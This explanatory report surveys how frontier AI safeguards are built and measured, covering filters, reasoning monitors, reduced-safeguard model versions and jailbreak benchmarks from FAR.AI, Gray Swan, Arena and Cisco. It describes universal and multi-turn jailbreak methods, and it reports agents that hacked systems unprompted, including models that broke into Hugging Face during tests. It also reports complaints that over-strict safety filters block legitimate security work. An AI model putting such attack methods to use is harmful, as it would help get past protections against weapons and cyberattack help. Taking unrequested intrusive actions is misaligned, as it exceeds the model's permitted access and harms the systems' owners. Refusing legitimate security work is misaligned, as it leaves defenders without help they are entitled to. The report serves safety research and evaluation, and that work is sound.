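# How the strength of built-in safeguards varies across frontier AI models, and why wide availability complicates containment

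## What built-in safeguards are and which versions of a model lack them

Built-in safeguards are measures a developer puts into or around an AI model to stop it from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build and sell to the public. A model that can teach virology to a student or find flaws in a bank's software can also help someone who wants to make a weapon or rob the bank. Developers therefore put their strongest safeguards on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

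The nonprofit research group FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably getting past a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Knowing what the safeguards are made of can help explain such differences.

A model, in the narrow sense, is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set by training. A model-level safeguard is a trained tendency to refuse, stored in those numbers. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor that the developer runs on its own servers, outside the file. Anyone who copies the file gets the trained tendency but not the filters or monitors.

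### The path of one dangerous request

Most people use frontier models that are hosted, meaning they run only on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Suppose a user asks a hosted model for software that would break into a hospital's network. Developers arrange their layers of safeguards differently and publish only part of the design, so the following account of how such a request is handled combines what OpenAI and Anthropic have described.

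The first layer of safeguards depends on the user's account. OpenAI reserves its specialist hacking models for approved customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for those customers, access depends on the approved organization and project, and knowing the model's name is not enough. OpenAI also rates ordinary accounts by risk. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses a broader range of security questions from accounts rated as higher-risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company that runs the service controls this layer and can change an account's status at once.

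The next safeguard is the input filter, which is usually a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's public model of September 2026, describes a two-stage filter for hacking requests. First, a small probe reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, and flags any exchange that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block. The probe screens all traffic, but it takes much less computation than the language model, which runs only on the flagged part. When the filter blocks a request, on most interfaces Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

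The developer also controls the filter and can change it without touching the model's parameters, though how long this takes depends on the kind of filter. A dedicated classifier takes time to train but may perform better on complex risks, according to OpenAI's 2025 technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter model that instead takes its rules from a written policy. Rewriting a policy or lowering a threshold takes only hours. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and by June 11 had changed the behavior of one group of its safeguards, those on frontier language model development, according to the changelog in the model's system card (2026).

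If the filter lets the hospital request through, the model's own trained refusal is the next obstacle. Developers instill it after the main training by rewarding some answers and penalizing others. This is difficult because many questions are dual-use, meaning that the same words can come from a harmless person or a dangerous one. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a holiday show or a bomb. OpenAI's older training taught the model to judge the request and then comply or refuse. Since GPT-5, in August 2025, the company has trained on the safety of the answer, so the model can give partial help. Only someone who holds the parameters can change this layer. Because the file contains no rule to edit, the developer has to train the model further, test it again and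 deploy the new version.

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can run a monitor on that text. OpenAI uses classifiers to check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorized. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may then be asked to review the action before the task continues, while in the API the task stops. Like the filters, this monitor runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can adjust it about as quickly.

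An output filter checks the model's answer, sometimes while the user is reading it. Anthropic's system can block a request before or after the reply begins, according to the company's help page for customers. For API customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to store, the company blocks individual requests, and an error can cut off a reply partway through.

Misuse that gets past these safeguards may still be detected later. When it announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule that it keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI suspends access when suspicious activity on an account passes a threshold. If a business customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the suspension can affect the whole organization. If it has, OpenAI can cut off the individual user after warnings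 and human review. Customers can appeal. This kind of review comes too late to stop the first dangerous answer, but it can help prevent later ones.

### One set of parameters, several versions

Because most of these layers sit outside the model file, a developer can switch them off for some users and leave them on for others. The version sold to the public has the full set, called production safeguards. A reduced-safeguard version is the same model with some or all of the layers switched off, for testing or for users the developer has vetted.

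Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters but different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos, which has looser safeguards on biology and hacking, is available only to vetted people and organizations. During training there was also a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards in one part and none in another. The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. It did not report separate scores for Fable 5.1, because Fable's filters send hacking tasks to the older Opus 4.8 and the results are nearly the same as that model's.

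OpenAI does something similar under a single name. When it announced the limited release of Astra's hacking abilities, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the "alpha testers" with full access included the US government and companies in its vetted-access program for cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to name the companies.

A test by SecureBio, which evaluates the biological risks of AI, shows most clearly how much the version matters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of OpenAI's November 2026 model. One benchmark consisted of requests for help getting DNA orders past commercial suppliers' safety screening, which a responsible model should refuse.

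| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Production safeguards | 100% |
| Biology filters off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Biology filters off, updated variant | 100% |
| No biology safeguards of either kind | 0% |

The production version refused every request because the filters blocked them all, so its perfect score hid the fact that the trained refusal underneath had almost vanished. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this benchmark even with the filters off. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and received updated variants on November 6, eleven days before the public release. The trained refusal mattered even though ordinary users would never have reached it, because attackers can get around filters and developers switch them off for trusted customers.

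Outsiders often cannot tell which version of a model they are using. Anthropic had promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5, but the newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that even professional testers could not easily tell whether they were getting the strong model or a weaker one under the same name.

Open-weight models also exist in versions that their developers did not choose, because anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them. Whoever downloads the model decides whether to use any filters, and can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. Some users instead reach the model through an inference provider, a company that hosts models for others and may or may not add its own filters. The version on a cautious company's website can therefore have few protections in common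 with a version of the same name on a stranger's computer.

A comparison of models' safeguards needs to specify which version of each model was tested, because the choice affects the ranking. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests closed models on the developer's own service and open-weight models on local machines without filters. It explains in *Toward a safer future* (2026) that this simulates how a motivated person could approach each model. The method is sensible for measuring what such a person can get, but poor for finding out which developer trains refusals better, because only the closed models are tested with filters.

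### Misuse and unexpected actions

Misuse occurs when someone who wants to cause harm asks a model for help. An unexpected action is a harmful step that a model takes while pursuing a task, without any user asking for it. OpenAI treats the two as separate pathways to serious harm from Astra and requires protection against both.

In a second version of the hospital example, an employee asks an AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out a long series of steps, to fetch a report from the hospital's database. The password has expired, so the agent looks for another way in, finds a security flaw and exploits it. This is the same break-in that the attacker wanted, but the employee's request contained nothing for the model to refuse and little for an input filter to flag.

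A trained refusal is mainly a response to what a person asks. In the second case, the harmful step comes partway through a legitimate job, as one of perhaps hundreds of actions, and the model itself chose it as a means to the goal. Training a model to refuse requests for attack software may or may not make it less likely to attack something on its own initiative, and a refusal score doesn't show which. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a real incident of this kind, in which models with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's internal tests, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

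Developers therefore test for the two risks separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks in a chapter on robustness and the model's obedience to restrictions in a chapter on alignment, the field concerned with making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Some safeguards protect against both risks. A filter that looks for attack code can flag it whether a criminal requested it or the model wrote it unprompted, and a monitor on reasoning and actions can stop an agent in the middle of a job. Because of this overlap, a developer that switches off the hacking filters so that trusted experts can work also removes a check on the model's own unexpected actions, which the experts' good intentions do not prevent.

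### How safeguards fail, and what containment means

A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on a single request, so the attacker has to start over for the next one. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject, which FAR.AI defines as more than three quarters of them. Universal jailbreaks are more serious because making a weapon or attacking a network requires many answers from the model.

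The break rate, which some researchers call the attack success rate, is the share of attempts in which the safeguards fail. Even when this rate is low, someone who tries many times can be likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and the provider of a hosted model may ban an account before it makes 100 attempts. No provider monitors attempts on a downloaded model, so the same break rate is more worrying there than on a hosted one.

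A developer could bring the break rate to zero by making the model refuse everything, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Artificial Analysis combines both measures in one score and gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests. Anthropic admitted that it had tuned Fable 5's filters to be stricter than ideal. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified and mistaken blocks. David Bianco of Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, argues in *The safety penalty* (2026) that restrictive models slow down security teams responding to an attack, while the attackers work without such constraints.

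In this report, containment means limiting the harm from a model after someone has found a problem with it, for example by tightening a filter, closing accounts or withdrawing the model from service. AI companies often use the word differently. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* uses it to mean isolating models during training and testing so that they cannot reach the internet or other computers. This report calls that sandboxing. Unlike sandboxing, containment may have to deal with a model that is no longer in its developer's hands.

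## What it costs to break four leading models

FAR.AI based its claim of a hundredfold gap on tests it ran between late June and mid-July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked four models through their developers' APIs: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They tried the same 1,500 jailbreaks on each model and found hundreds of universal ones each for Grok and Gemini, but none for Claude or GPT-5.6.

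### The requests and the attacks

For the test, the researchers assembled 360 requests that any model ought to refuse, with 72 in each of five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical requests for information that has little use except to cause harm, though the asker states no intention. The other half are simpler and make the harmful aim plain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that the researchers had jailbroken, generated most of the requests, and two outside experts rated each of the technical ones. The experts agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where schools and industry use many of the same materials and procedures.

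Before attacking the models, the researchers gave each one 360 harmful requests in plain wording, ten times each. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave harmful answers to one request, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15. When the researchers asked the models only to classify the requests, even Grok 4.5 labeled 359 of them harmful. The models with weaker safeguards could therefore recognize these requests as dangerous, at least when they were worded plainly.

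The researchers built their attacks from 67 components, taken mostly from published papers, public code and online forums. The components can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, assembled another 500 from components that tend to work.

Running every attack on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and kept it if it worked on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests and again kept it if it worked on at least half. Finally, they tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the subject and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 54 (75%). They filtered each subject separately, so an attack could be dropped in chemistry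 but kept in cyber. The filtering probably lost few good attacks, because one with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

### What the attacks achieved

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
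| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one subject. Expertise made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert ones were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The red-teamer had not tuned the attacks to either model, so an attacker who tuned them would probably find more. The expert attacks did best in nearly the same subjects as the random ones, which suggests that they exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover new ones.

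Biology was the exception to Grok's and Gemini's weakness, since no attack was universal there against any of the four models. Ten of the expert attacks had been universal in biology against Grok 4.3, the previous version, so xAI had improved something there. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks, like their successors.

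The biology result may be due to both companies blocking many biology requests before the model starts to write. When the researchers sent their requests without any jailbreak, Google's API rejected at least 97% of those on biology, and xAI's rejected more than 80%. Neither rejected any cyber requests. But blocking plain requests is neither sufficient nor necessary to stop the attacks. In chemistry, xAI's API rejected 39% of plain requests, and Grok 4.5 still had universal jailbreaks, while OpenAI's rejected under 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. Anthropic's API rejected every plain request in every subject.

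FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstated one result. It described $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one subject, and no attack was universal in biology.

### How a success rate becomes a price

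The figures of $58 and $278 are averages. The researchers divided their spending on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Multiplying each average by that number gives total spending of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The cost per jailbreak differs more than the counts do because the total search costs also differ. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini (63 against 18), and the search on Gemini cost 1.37 times as much in total, so each Gemini jailbreak cost about 4.8 times as much to find (3.5 × 1.37). The higher total is weak evidence of stronger safeguards, because the cost of an attempt depends on the company's prices and on how much text the model reads and writes. If Google halved its prices, Gemini would look half as robust by this measure, even though the same jailbreaks would still work.

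A simple average also fits a real attacker poorly, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore model an attacker on a budget, who takes attacks from the pool in random order and tries each on eight requests. If an attack works on at least four, the attacker extends the trial to 103 requests, and stops searching once an attack passes at 75%. The expected cost is a product:

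cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one passes × correction for near-duplicates

The 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. The attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting an attack whose true success rate is only 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. The normal distribution gives the values 1.645 and 0.842 for these two requirements, and the sample size is then

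((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103.

An example with invented numbers shows how the cost formula works. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and the pool holds 1,000 attacks, of which 5% pass the eight-request screen and ten are certain to pass the full trial. The attacker makes eight attempts with every attack and another 95 with each one that passes the screen, for an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per attack. Since one attack in 100 works, the attacker goes through about 100 before finding one. The expected cost is $0.10 × 12.75 × 100 = $127.50.

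Because few real attacks are certain to pass, the formula gives each one a weight between 0 and 1, equal to its chance of passing both the screen and the full trial, and adds up the weights. Before calculating that chance, it marks down middling attacks. It gives no credit to an attack that worked on half the requests or fewer, and treats one that worked on more than 90% as fully reliable. An attack that worked on exactly 75% of requests, the minimum to be universal, gets a weight of about 0.36, while one that worked on 80% gets about 0.96.

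The last term deals with near-duplicates. Ten working attacks may be ten versions of one idea, in which case the model has one weakness and not ten, and a random search takes longer to hit it. The formula measures the overlap between two attacks as the number of components they share, divided by the number of different components in the two together. Suppose that each of the ten working attacks in the example has three components and that any two of them share one. Two attacks then contain five different components between them, so their overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The effective number of distinct attacks is

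10² ÷ (10 + 90 × 0.2) ≈ 3.6,

where 90 is the number of ordered pairs among ten attacks. The correction is 10 ÷ 3.6, or about 2.8, which raises the expected cost from $127.50 to $357. If the attacks had no components in common, the correction would be 1. If all ten were identical, it would be 10.

The full formula gives these costs by subject:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
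|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

By this measure, Gemini costs two to three times as much to break as Grok in the four subjects where both failed, a smaller gap than the simple averages suggest. If the attacker skips the eight-request screen, the cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied the length of the screen, the threshold for a universal jailbreak and several other settings.

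The choice of formula changes which of a model's subjects looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch announcement put the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber, its cheapest subject, at $24. In the table above, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok failed. The $24 appears to be the simple average for cyber. Many similar or barely universal attacks would lower that average, but the full formula gives them less weight.

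These figures, which are not market prices, assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and exclude the work of building it.

### What zero finds can establish

The formula would divide by zero for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues instead calculated a lower bound, using a standard method for events that never occur in a sample. If a share *r* of all possible random attacks were universal, the chance that 1,000 random picks would all miss would be (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that at most about three attacks in 1,000 are universal. An attacker picking at random would then need to try at least 333 on average, and the lower bound is the cost of those 333 attempts.

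The true cost could be slightly above this bound or a thousand times higher, and there may be no universal jailbreak of this kind to find. The bound applies to the average, so an individual attacker could get lucky and succeed early. It also depends on how many attacks the testers tried. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 random attacks and failed every time, the bound would have doubled without any change in the safeguards.

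The $14,200 figure deserves some doubt. It appears in every cell where no break was found, for all four models, although the price of an attempt differs between them. By the reasoning above, 1,000 failures support an average cost of at least a third of the testing bill. The random search on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,650 across all five subjects. A third of that is about $1,200, before any correction for near-duplicates, so $14,200 for Grok in biology alone looks too high. It seems safer to read "over $14,200" as "none found" than as a measurement of a particular model.

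The counts support the same conclusion without relying on dollar figures. If none of 500 expert attacks is universal, the same method puts the true share of universal attacks below about 0.6%, compared with 77% for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, the gap is again more than a hundredfold. The comparison is rough because the 500 attacks share components, so they are not independent trials.

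### Errors and omissions

Three automated graders judged each attempt by checking whether the answer complied with the request, was relevant, and contained at least half the harmful details on a checklist. The researchers also labeled 600 answers by hand and rechecked those where their labels and the graders' disagreed. The graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attempts (8 of 354) and missed 23.6% of the successful ones (58 of 246).

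Attempts wrongly graded as successes hardly affect the result, because errors at that rate would almost never add up to 54 successes out of 72. The successes that graders missed matter more. If they missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology they missed 33%, so the same attack would score only 67% and fall short. The miss rate can't have been the same for every attack, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached 75% in biology. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence for Grok and Gemini than the same result would be in cyber, where the graders missed only 11%.

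The graders' miss rate is unknown for the two strongest developers. Of the 600 answers, 200 came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the human reviewers judged that none of these was a successful jailbreak. That is consistent with the zero counts for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but without any successful jailbreaks, there is no way to calculate how often the graders would miss one.

Grok and Gemini used their highest reasoning level throughout, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a medium level in the first stage and a high one after that. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage and makes their resistance more convincing.

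Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The graders looked for specific, relevant detail, so a confident answer with the wrong quantities could have passed. Timm and colleagues cite research in which capable models kept their abilities when jailbroken, and they doubt that such errors could explain such large differences between models. That seems reasonable for the ranking, but it doesn't establish how much an attacker's $58 would actually help them.

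The most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the attack to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left them out because each requires a long and expensive search against the live model, though they acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In FAR.AI's own earlier experiment on layered filters, from July 2025 and summarized on its *News* page, an adaptive method succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios, while conventional attacks succeeded in none. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work with developers, reports that his team found several attacks on OpenAI's systems and Anthropic's filters, then helped the companies fix the weaknesses.

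At least one of the two models that withstood every attack does have a universal jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the FAR.AI researchers, describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The article also mentions an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, limited to a narrow part of cybersecurity.

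The July test also involved only chat. The researchers sent a message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and graded the text of the reply. They did not give the models tools or long tasks, so the results don't measure how well the safeguards work in an agent or whether a model takes unexpected actions. In September 2026, FAR.AI tried an adaptive attack on Qoder CLI, an AI coding tool, and according to the *News* page it succeeded on 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests. Qoder was not part of the July comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that a good score in chat carries over to software that uses a model.

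### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI also used its collection of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds in the collection can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard in July, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack.

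Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it. The necessary defenses are all publicly described and already in use at other companies, so a model that fails is open to attacks that its competitors stop. A model that meets the standard has resisted one family of non-adaptive attacks in five subjects, and it may still fail against a patient expert or in a subject that FAR.AI did not test. The standard also doesn't test whether a model refuses harmless requests. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems.

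The July ranking may already be out of date. FAR.AI promised to add new models as they came out, but its *News* page listed no update by late October 2026. F5, a security company that runs a separate index, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026). In a later ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 placed third. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers dozens of models, includes November 2026 results for newer models from Google and OpenAI, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

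## How often safeguards fail across many models

FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards on four models. Comparisons of dozens of models usually report a break rate instead, which is the share of attempts that succeed. This rate is simpler to measure but harder to interpret, because an attempt may be a single message, a whole conversation or a task that an agent carries out, and the rate also depends on who is attacking and what they ask for.

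### Break rates for weapons requests

The testing company Gray Swan publishes break rates for 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers attack each model with jailbreaks, some in a single message and some spread over a conversation. They draw on attacks that people devised in the company's public contests, and they keep the test items private so that the items stay out of training data. These are the results for three hosted models from November 2026:

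| Model | Chemical break rate | Biological break rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon failed about four times as often as Astra in chemistry and twice as often in biology. All three models did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak there for any of them. The results are compatible because breaking a safeguard on one request is much easier than finding an attack that works on three quarters of requests.

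From November 16 to 27, Gray Swan also ran a public contest in which 4,508 people attacked 26 models without knowing which was which. They sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or with 2.8% of messages. Among the 24 ranked models, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 of the participants, about one in four, broke any safeguards, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% rate therefore overstates the success of a typical beginner, who failed every time, and understates that of a skilled attacker. Counting each message separately also lowers the rate, because someone who needs ten messages to get a harmful answer adds nine failures and only one break.

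For the same reasons, changes between contests are hard to interpret. In a spring 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, a rate of 3.4%. That contest covered 44 specific harmful behaviors by agents. The slightly lower rate in 2026 isn't good evidence of progress, because the models, participants and targets had all changed.

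### Open-weight models as agents

Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by users' blind votes. In December 2026 it published a test of how 15 open-weight models respond to dangerous requests when they work as agents. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each model every request five times in a sandbox without internet access, for a total of about 55,000 runs. Other models then graded whether the agent had actually helped.

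On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often (3.6%), followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (8.4%). M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, complied most often (44.2%). The models helped with fraud more often (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%).

In 29.5% of cases, the model also used a tool at least once before refusing. A test that graded only the final message would count these cases as successes for the safeguards. The figure covers any action, however, and looking through a folder is less serious than sending a message to a victim.

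A model's first move strongly predicted whether it would comply. Models that started by using a tool went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that started with text. If every run began in one of these two ways, the 15% average implies that about half started with a tool. Developers could require agents to write something before they act, but this might change little if models start with a tool because they have not noticed that the request is harmful.

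Arena describes the ranking as a preview. No human followed up on the models' replies, and the test did not include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test in the same way.

### What repeated attempts add

Because Arena ran every request five times, its data can be used to check a common way of turning a break rate into a risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

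1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.15 and *k* = 5, this gives 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. The share of requests on which the models complied at least once in five runs was much lower:

| | One run | Five runs, by the formula | Five runs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 15% | 56% | 28.8% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 95% | 68.3% |

The formula's estimate is too high because it assumes that every request has the same chance of getting through. A model may refuse some requests every time and grant others almost every time, so another try makes much difference only for the requests in between.

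A simple example comes close to Arena's average. Suppose a model complies half the time with 30% of the requests and never with the other 70%. Its average over single runs is 0.30 × 0.5 = 15%. After five runs, it has complied at least once with 0.30 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 29% of the requests, almost exactly what Arena measured. The true pattern is surely more complicated, and some of the gap comes from averaging over strong and weak models. But MiniMax's model shows a large gap on its own, so differences between requests must account for much of it.

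Two models with the same average break rate can have very different weaknesses. For example, one model might always fail on the same 5% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 5% chance of failing on each try at any request. After 20 tries at each request, the first model will still have failed on only 5% of requests, while the second will have failed at least once on about 64%. The second model is more dangerous if an attacker keeps trying, but the first is easier to fix because its developer can find the requests that break it and train on them.

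The average also depends on which requests the testers chose. Arena's 15% would have been higher with a larger share of fraud requests, even with no change in how the models behaved. For someone who wants one particular thing, the relevant figure is the break rate for that request, which may be close to zero or close to 100%.

Arena repeated each request unchanged, whereas a determined person would reword it after a refusal. Rewording can make a request much more likely to succeed, so real attackers could exceed the 28.8%. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports on contests in which people attacked 50 agents from ten leading developers. Only about one chat in 25 produced a violation, but participants eventually got a violation from every agent. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker could also reuse other people's methods.

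For the biological requests in Gray Swan's benchmark, the formula gives a 25% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at least once in ten attempts, and a 47% chance for Gemini 4 Neon. The chance is probably lower for someone who sends the same prompt ten times, and it may be higher for someone who learns from each refusal.

### Single messages and long conversations

Learning from refusals requires a conversation, but many standard benchmarks send one message and grade one reply. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran both kinds of test for Cisco on 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, and across all the models they made 6,986 attacks within 1,456 longer conversations, adapting as they went. The order of the models changed considerably:

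| Model | Break rate, single messages | Break rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 failed about a twelfth as often as Nova 2 Lite on single messages, but three times as often in conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal failure rates on single messages and clearly different ones in conversations.

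It makes sense that most models did worse in conversations. To resist a single message, a model has to recognize one harmful request. In a conversation, the attacker can see why a request failed and present it differently, or work toward the goal in small steps that each look harmless. The model has to track where the whole exchange is heading, and training on single requests may not teach it that.

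The improvement in Amazon's models is harder to explain. One likely reason is that the two tests appear to cover different subjects. The single-message failures were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, while the conversations covered subjects such as murder and bomb threats. A model that allows profanity more readily than violence would do better in the conversation test, however long the conversations were. Smaller models may also lose track of a long attack and fail to produce what the attacker wants. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, the small versions of GPT-5.4, had break rates of about 12% in conversations, half that of the full model. Conley and Chang didn't test either explanation.

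The sample is large enough to show large differences between models, but not small ones. With an average of about 466 conversational attacks per model, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 is roughly plus or minus four percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because each conversation included several attacks. GPT-5.4's 24.7% is clearly worse than Nova 2 Lite's 7.9%, but the six models that scored between 11% and 14% are too close to rank reliably.

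The two rows for Grok are the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on halved its break rate in conversations, so a single row for the model could have ranked it quite differently depending on the setting. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that companies add to their finished products, so the break rates may be higher than users of those products would see.

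### Four chatbots under covert test

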